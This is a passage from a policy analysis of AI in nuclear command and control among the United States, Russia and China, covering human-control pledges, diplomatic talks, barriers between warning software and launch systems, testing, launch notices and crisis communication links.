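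None of this amounts to a joint Russian-Chinese nuclear force. Luchina sees no prospect of a real alliance, because neither country wants to get involved in the other's conflicts. There is no public evidence of shared targets, joint launch procedures or a promise to fight for each other. Russia also has reasons to be wary of China. Luchina quotes the arms-control specialist Alexei Arbatov, who points out that Chinese missiles could hit cities and nuclear bases in European Russia. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that secret Russian military papers from 2008 to 2014 described rehearsals for using tactical nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion.

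Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that "one part of Russia likes" China's build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. Luchina mentions the drawback that a stronger China may draw Washington's attention away from talks with Moscow. The benefit seems to outweigh this drawback so far, since Russia has not publicly pressed China to limit its forces.

Although the rivalry has two sides in diplomacy, it would still have three in a nuclear crisis, because Xi and Putin would receive separate warnings and make separate decisions. American planners have some reason to prepare for both opponents at once, but they would be wrong to assume that a launch by one had the other's approval. Software that grouped Russian and Chinese forces as a single enemy would build that assumption into every alert. Any of these would justify grouping them: a live exchange of warning data between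 the two countries, joint exercises with nuclear forces, or Russian and Chinese alert levels that rose together without a common American cause.

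## Would agreements on human control work among three powers?

The United States and China have agreed on one point about AI and nuclear weapons, and Russia has not joined them. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments made this public, but they signed no treaty, did not define "human control" and set up no way to check on each other.

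### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, and describes the Lima sentence as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

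Talks resumed in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just met while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and what Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

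Neither version defines "incident", so a company's chatbot helping a hacker might qualify while a fault in missile-warning software might not. The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That promise is closer to the nuclear problem, although *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

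The two governments gave different accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, quotes Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not report that Trump agreed or mention military AI.

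Bessent's wording also changed during the interview, from "any military decisions" to only "major" operations. Being "involved" in a decision is a weaker condition than the control Biden and Xi affirmed, because a person can be involved by glancing at a screen. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the same meeting Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Lima sentence therefore remains the clearest commitment on nuclear weapons, and a different American administration made it.

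### Russia, the five nuclear-weapon states and the United Nations

Russia's nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but Russia has made no publicly known pledge about AI like the one in Lima. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should stay in control while insisting that each country choose how. They have also opposed new binding rules. Perimeter may partly explain the lack of a pledge, since promising human control would lead others to ask what that system does.

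The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Their officials have met regularly since 2009. In January 2022 the five governments jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to strengthen measures against unintended use of nuclear weapons, but they did not mention AI. Later that year the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia and China did not join that commitment.

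The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed document. The five nuclear-weapon states were still talking in the autumn, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). But Perry World House notes that governments have made no formal commitment against letting machines launch nuclear weapons, even though they find the idea easy to disavow.

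In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later it passed another, urging nuclear-armed countries to keep human control over command systems that use AI. More than 100 countries voted for that resolution, but none of the three major nuclear powers did, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had accepted much the same principle in its own statements, so its vote is weak evidence that it wants machines to launch weapons and better evidence that nuclear powers do not want other countries to write the rules.

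The same division appeared at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

Pressure has also come from people outside government. On 16 July 2026, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes it as the outcome of an assembly that feared humans were rapidly losing control over existential decisions. Some 200 people attended, including AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic leaders (Catholic Culture, *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*). The signatories want to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars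 sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). The declaration binds no government, but it may matter more to the AI companies, whose help the signatories asked for and whose staff took part in the discussions.

### What would a pledge leave out?

If Russia joined the Lima statement, all three countries would have promised not to let a machine order a nuclear launch. This would be useful because the experiment on British politicians suggested that a government might gain bargaining power by automating a threat, and a shared pledge would give governments a stronger reason not to try.

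But the pledge would not prevent most of the mistakes that worry analysts, because in those cases a person makes the decision on bad information. In the earlier warning example, a person ordered every mistaken attack, so a ban on machine launch would have prevented none. Nor would a ban help if American software wrongly attributed a satellite failure to Russia and the president believed it, or if a false report misled three governments in the same hour.

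The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers more, because "informing" a decision includes warning and analysis. Even so, an officer reading and approving a machine's summary arguably counts as human involvement. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the STRATCOM commander as saying in March that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse large streams of data. The United States can use AI this way and still keep its promise about launch decisions.

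In his September editorial for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another accountable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. The three countries have some existing arrangements to build on, but each arrangement covers only two of the three.

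| Arrangement | United States–Russia | Russia–China | United States–China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between leaders | 1963 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Duty to report unidentified objects on warning systems | 1971 | None known | None known |
| Advance notice of missile launches | 1988 | 2009 | No standing agreement known |
| Promise not to aim missiles at each other | 1994 | 1994 | 1998 |
| Statement on human control of nuclear use | None known | None known | 2024 |
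| Channel for AI incidents | None known | None known | Agreed in 2026 |

### Barriers between warning software and launch orders

Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. In one possible design, warning software could show results on officers' screens but would have no connection to the equipment that transmits launch orders. An officer would have to check the president's code and then enter the order by hand.

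This would guard against a machine launching weapons, and against a hacker who took over the warning software and tried to send an order through it. It would not help a president who believed a false warning. A stricter barrier could help by blocking software from drafting strike options until someone had contacted a sensor station directly, as American officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. This check would take a minute or two of a president's time.

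Any of the three countries could build such barriers without waiting for the other two, and doing so would make it safer. But its rivals could not easily check them. Inspectors would need to trace the connections inside a nuclear command system, and one new cable or software update could make their findings out of date. A government could demonstrate the design on a model, but could not prove that its real system used that design.

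### Tests of warning software

Testing addresses false alarms and wrong attribution. It could cover sunlit clouds, solar radio noise, jammed satellites, space launches and missiles that fly over a third country. Each government has its own reasons to run these tests and can do so alone.

Cooperation could still help, because one country may have recorded an unusual event that another has never seen. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina thinks a broad US-Chinese agreement on AI is unrealistic and suggests narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. The United States and China could compare test methods without Russia, and the tests would be no less useful to them.

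If the three militaries shared a set of test examples and adjusted their software to pass it, all three systems might fail in the same unfamiliar situation. Exchanging a list of dangerous conditions would be safer than exchanging the examples, and each country could then build its own. Compliance would be hard to check, since a government that reported a perfect score could have used an easy test or a different version of the program.

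### Launch notices and shared warning data

Advance notice of a launch prevents one kind of false alarm, in which a country mistakes a peaceful rocket for an attack. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Russia and China have a similar agreement. The United States and China do not, but they could make one without Russia.

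Compliance with a launch-notice agreement is unusually easy to check, because satellites detect the launch and the other countries know whether they received a notice beforehand. A false notice would do little to disguise an attack, since a warning about one test missile would not explain 50. Notices should go straight to the warning centres, in a form their software can match with a radar track, so that they don't get lost as Norway's did in 1995.

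Sharing live warning data is more ambitious, but it could let a third power help check an alarm. Suppose an American alarm reports Chinese missiles and has a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example. China would deny an attack whether or not one was happening, so its denial would be weak evidence. Suppose also that Russian sensors would detect 90 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If Russia honestly reports that it sees nothing, the chance that the American alarm is real falls to about 1 per cent. If American officers think Russia would hide a Chinese attack half the time, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent.

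Officers in the same room could compare data without connecting their systems, so a false track would not pass automatically from one country to the next. The United States and Russia tried this at the end of 1999, when Russian officers went to Colorado Springs to watch American warning data in case the year-2000 computer bug caused false alarms. In June 2000, the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

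Two countries could run such a centre without the third, but the country left out might fear that they were working together against it. Each participant could compare the shared data with its own satellite records, which would expose crude falsehoods but not everything a partner withheld.

### Crisis links that reach all three capitals

Crisis communication links help when a country blames the wrong party for an incident, or when one country's alert leads another to raise its own. A 1971 agreement between the United States and Russia (then the Soviet Union) comes close to what is needed. It requires each side to tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. China has no known equivalent agreement with either country.

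The new AI incident channel has the opposite gap, because it connects Washington with Beijing but not Moscow. If a software fault sent American satellites close to Chinese and Russian ones, Washington might use the channel to explain the fault to Beijing, but would have to use older links to reach Moscow. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that in a climate of mistrust, governments could take AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. If the explanation reached only Beijing, Moscow might still suspect that the satellite approach was deliberate.

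Separate calls can also leave each government guessing what the others have heard. In 1969, for example, China's leaders had to guess how Washington had replied to Moscow. A message sent to all three capitals at once would avoid this uncertainty. A country could also use a shared link to ask for time while it investigated, although the link would not stop an attacker from lying.

Two of the three countries can set up a communication link without the third, and pairs of them have done so repeatedly. Routine test messages can confirm that the equipment works, but not that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

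### Slower launch postures

Kimball also wants the major powers to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would help with the widest range of mistakes, because it would give leaders time to discover that an alarm was false, a message was forged or they had suspected the wrong party.

The United States is best placed to commit to human control without the other two. If it lost all 400 of its silo missiles, which carry one warhead each, it would still have about 1,000 of the 1,419 warheads in the 2023 treaty count, although an attack could also destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port. Russia and China keep a larger share of their retaliatory forces on land, so each would want stronger assurance about the other two countries. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which slows any launch, and an agreement now might discourage it from ending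 that practice.

The United States and the Soviet Union have acted without a treaty before. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and hundreds of missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within days.

Rivals can check some promises more easily than others. They cannot verify that a leader intends to wait. In the 1990s, all three countries promised not to aim missiles at one another, but crews could re-aim them in minutes without anyone noticing. Inspectors can check that warheads are in storage and count the ones that leave. But storing warheads creates another danger, because a country that began reloading in a crisis might gain an advantage over those that waited. With three powers, reloading against one rival would also threaten the other.

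### Is AI a promising opening?

Researchers at Perry World House think agreement may be easier on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone. They doubt that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major powers, and see more momentum behind efforts to manage AI. They plan to look for measures that both Beijing and Washington could support. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen would be one place to raise these measures.

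One objection is that governments want to stay flexible while a technology is new. An agreement on today's software might be out of date within a year. Perry World House replies that an agreement would stay useful for several years because militaries are slow to absorb AI. Admiral Correll's admission that the United States is behind in deploying new technology supports this. However, a single update can change how an installed program behaves, so an agreement would have to cover updates as well as purchases.

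Secrecy is harder to overcome. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Warning software is an extreme case, because an inspector who learned which signals it ignores would know how to hide an attack. Perry World House points out that much military AI comes from private companies, whose standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them. That would help governments agree on how to test software, but it wouldn't help them agree on whether a secret system had passed.

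Adding a third power makes each government less sure that all the others will comply. Suppose a government will accept a limit only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that every rival will keep to it. If it is 80 per cent sure of each rival on a software limit, and the rivals decide independently, it will accept the limit with one rival but not with two, because the chance that both comply is only 64 per cent. Satellites can count missile silos, so for a limit on silos it might be 95 per cent sure of each rival and about 90 per cent sure of both, a drop of 5 percentage points rather than 16.

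This obstacle applies only to promises that would leave a country worse off if its rivals cheated. If Russia secretly removed a barrier from its software, an American barrier would be no less useful to the United States. Russia and China have more to lose by giving up launch on warning while a rival keeps it, so they would probably need assurances that nobody yet knows how to check.
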